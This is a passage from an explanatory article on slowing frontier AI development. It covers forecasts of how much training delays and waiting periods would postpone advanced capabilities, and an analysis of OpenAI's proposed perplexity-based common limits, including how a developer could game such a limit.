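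### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group's computer model of AI progress can simulate the coming years with and without a particular policy, and the estimated delay is the difference between the dates when those capabilities arrive. The group reports a median, the middle value of the simulated results, because many of the model's inputs are uncertain.

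The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research and development continue while the training run is delayed, a point Lifland (2026) stresses in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. During the six weeks, its researchers can still test ideas with help from the models they already have, so the run in January can start with better methods. They mostly lose the extra help the new model would have given them if it had arrived on time. If that model would have sped up their research by 6%, going without it for 42 days would set them back 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, and the model behind the group's estimate is far more complicated.

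Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Amodei wanted time to protect the weights from theft, and six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if that date barely changed.

Although shorter, the 14-day waiting period would achieve more than the six-week delay because it applies again with every new model. Lifland's median estimate is that, if Anthropic kept it up, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, he estimates a delay of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. These estimates rest on generous assumptions, including that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

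*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers who can't yet use the newest AI carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, companies would have to hold back each new AI for nearly six months to gain a full year. These results come from one model and would change under different assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also assume that a company that waits can't lose its lead to a rival that doesn't.

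Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small," and he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland expects alignment to need many years of slower development. No American company has a lead over China that long, so he concludes that the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

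This is more drastic than anything Anthropic proposed and fairly close to the freeze the October protesters wanted, though it does not address sharing AI's benefits. It also covers what the United States should do if China refuses, which the protesters had left out.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different way to slow down. He published a graph showing that progress in pretraining had sped up remarkably over the past year or so, and proposed "common limits" that AI developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examined a simple version of the idea.

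The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies to train a model with a perplexity below a set number. Unlike a cap on operations, this limit would not weaken as companies found ways to train the same model with less compute, because it applies to the result of pretraining.

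Pachocki himself named four problems with the measure. Companies would struggle to compare scores, a score does not directly show whether a model has dangerous abilities, the measure misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The second and third are serious because companies now improve their models a great deal in later training.

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat a perplexity limit by training its model never to use the letter "z." The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give almost no probability to any token containing that letter, and a few very bad predictions can raise perplexity a lot. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 4, and its maker then trains it to give a probability of only 10<sup>−20</sup> to the one token in a hundred that contains a "z." Its perplexity would rise to more than 6, although it could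 still write software or plan a cyberattack about as well as before. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and that it could be one part of a larger set of rules.

Pachocki's idea resembles a conditional pause, since the companies would promise one another to stop at a certain point. He left the number and the milestone open, and no rival appears to have accepted the idea by early December. The developers would also choose the stopping point themselves and decide when they had done enough to go past it. Protesters outside his company's headquarters on October 20 had carried signs objecting to that arrangement.
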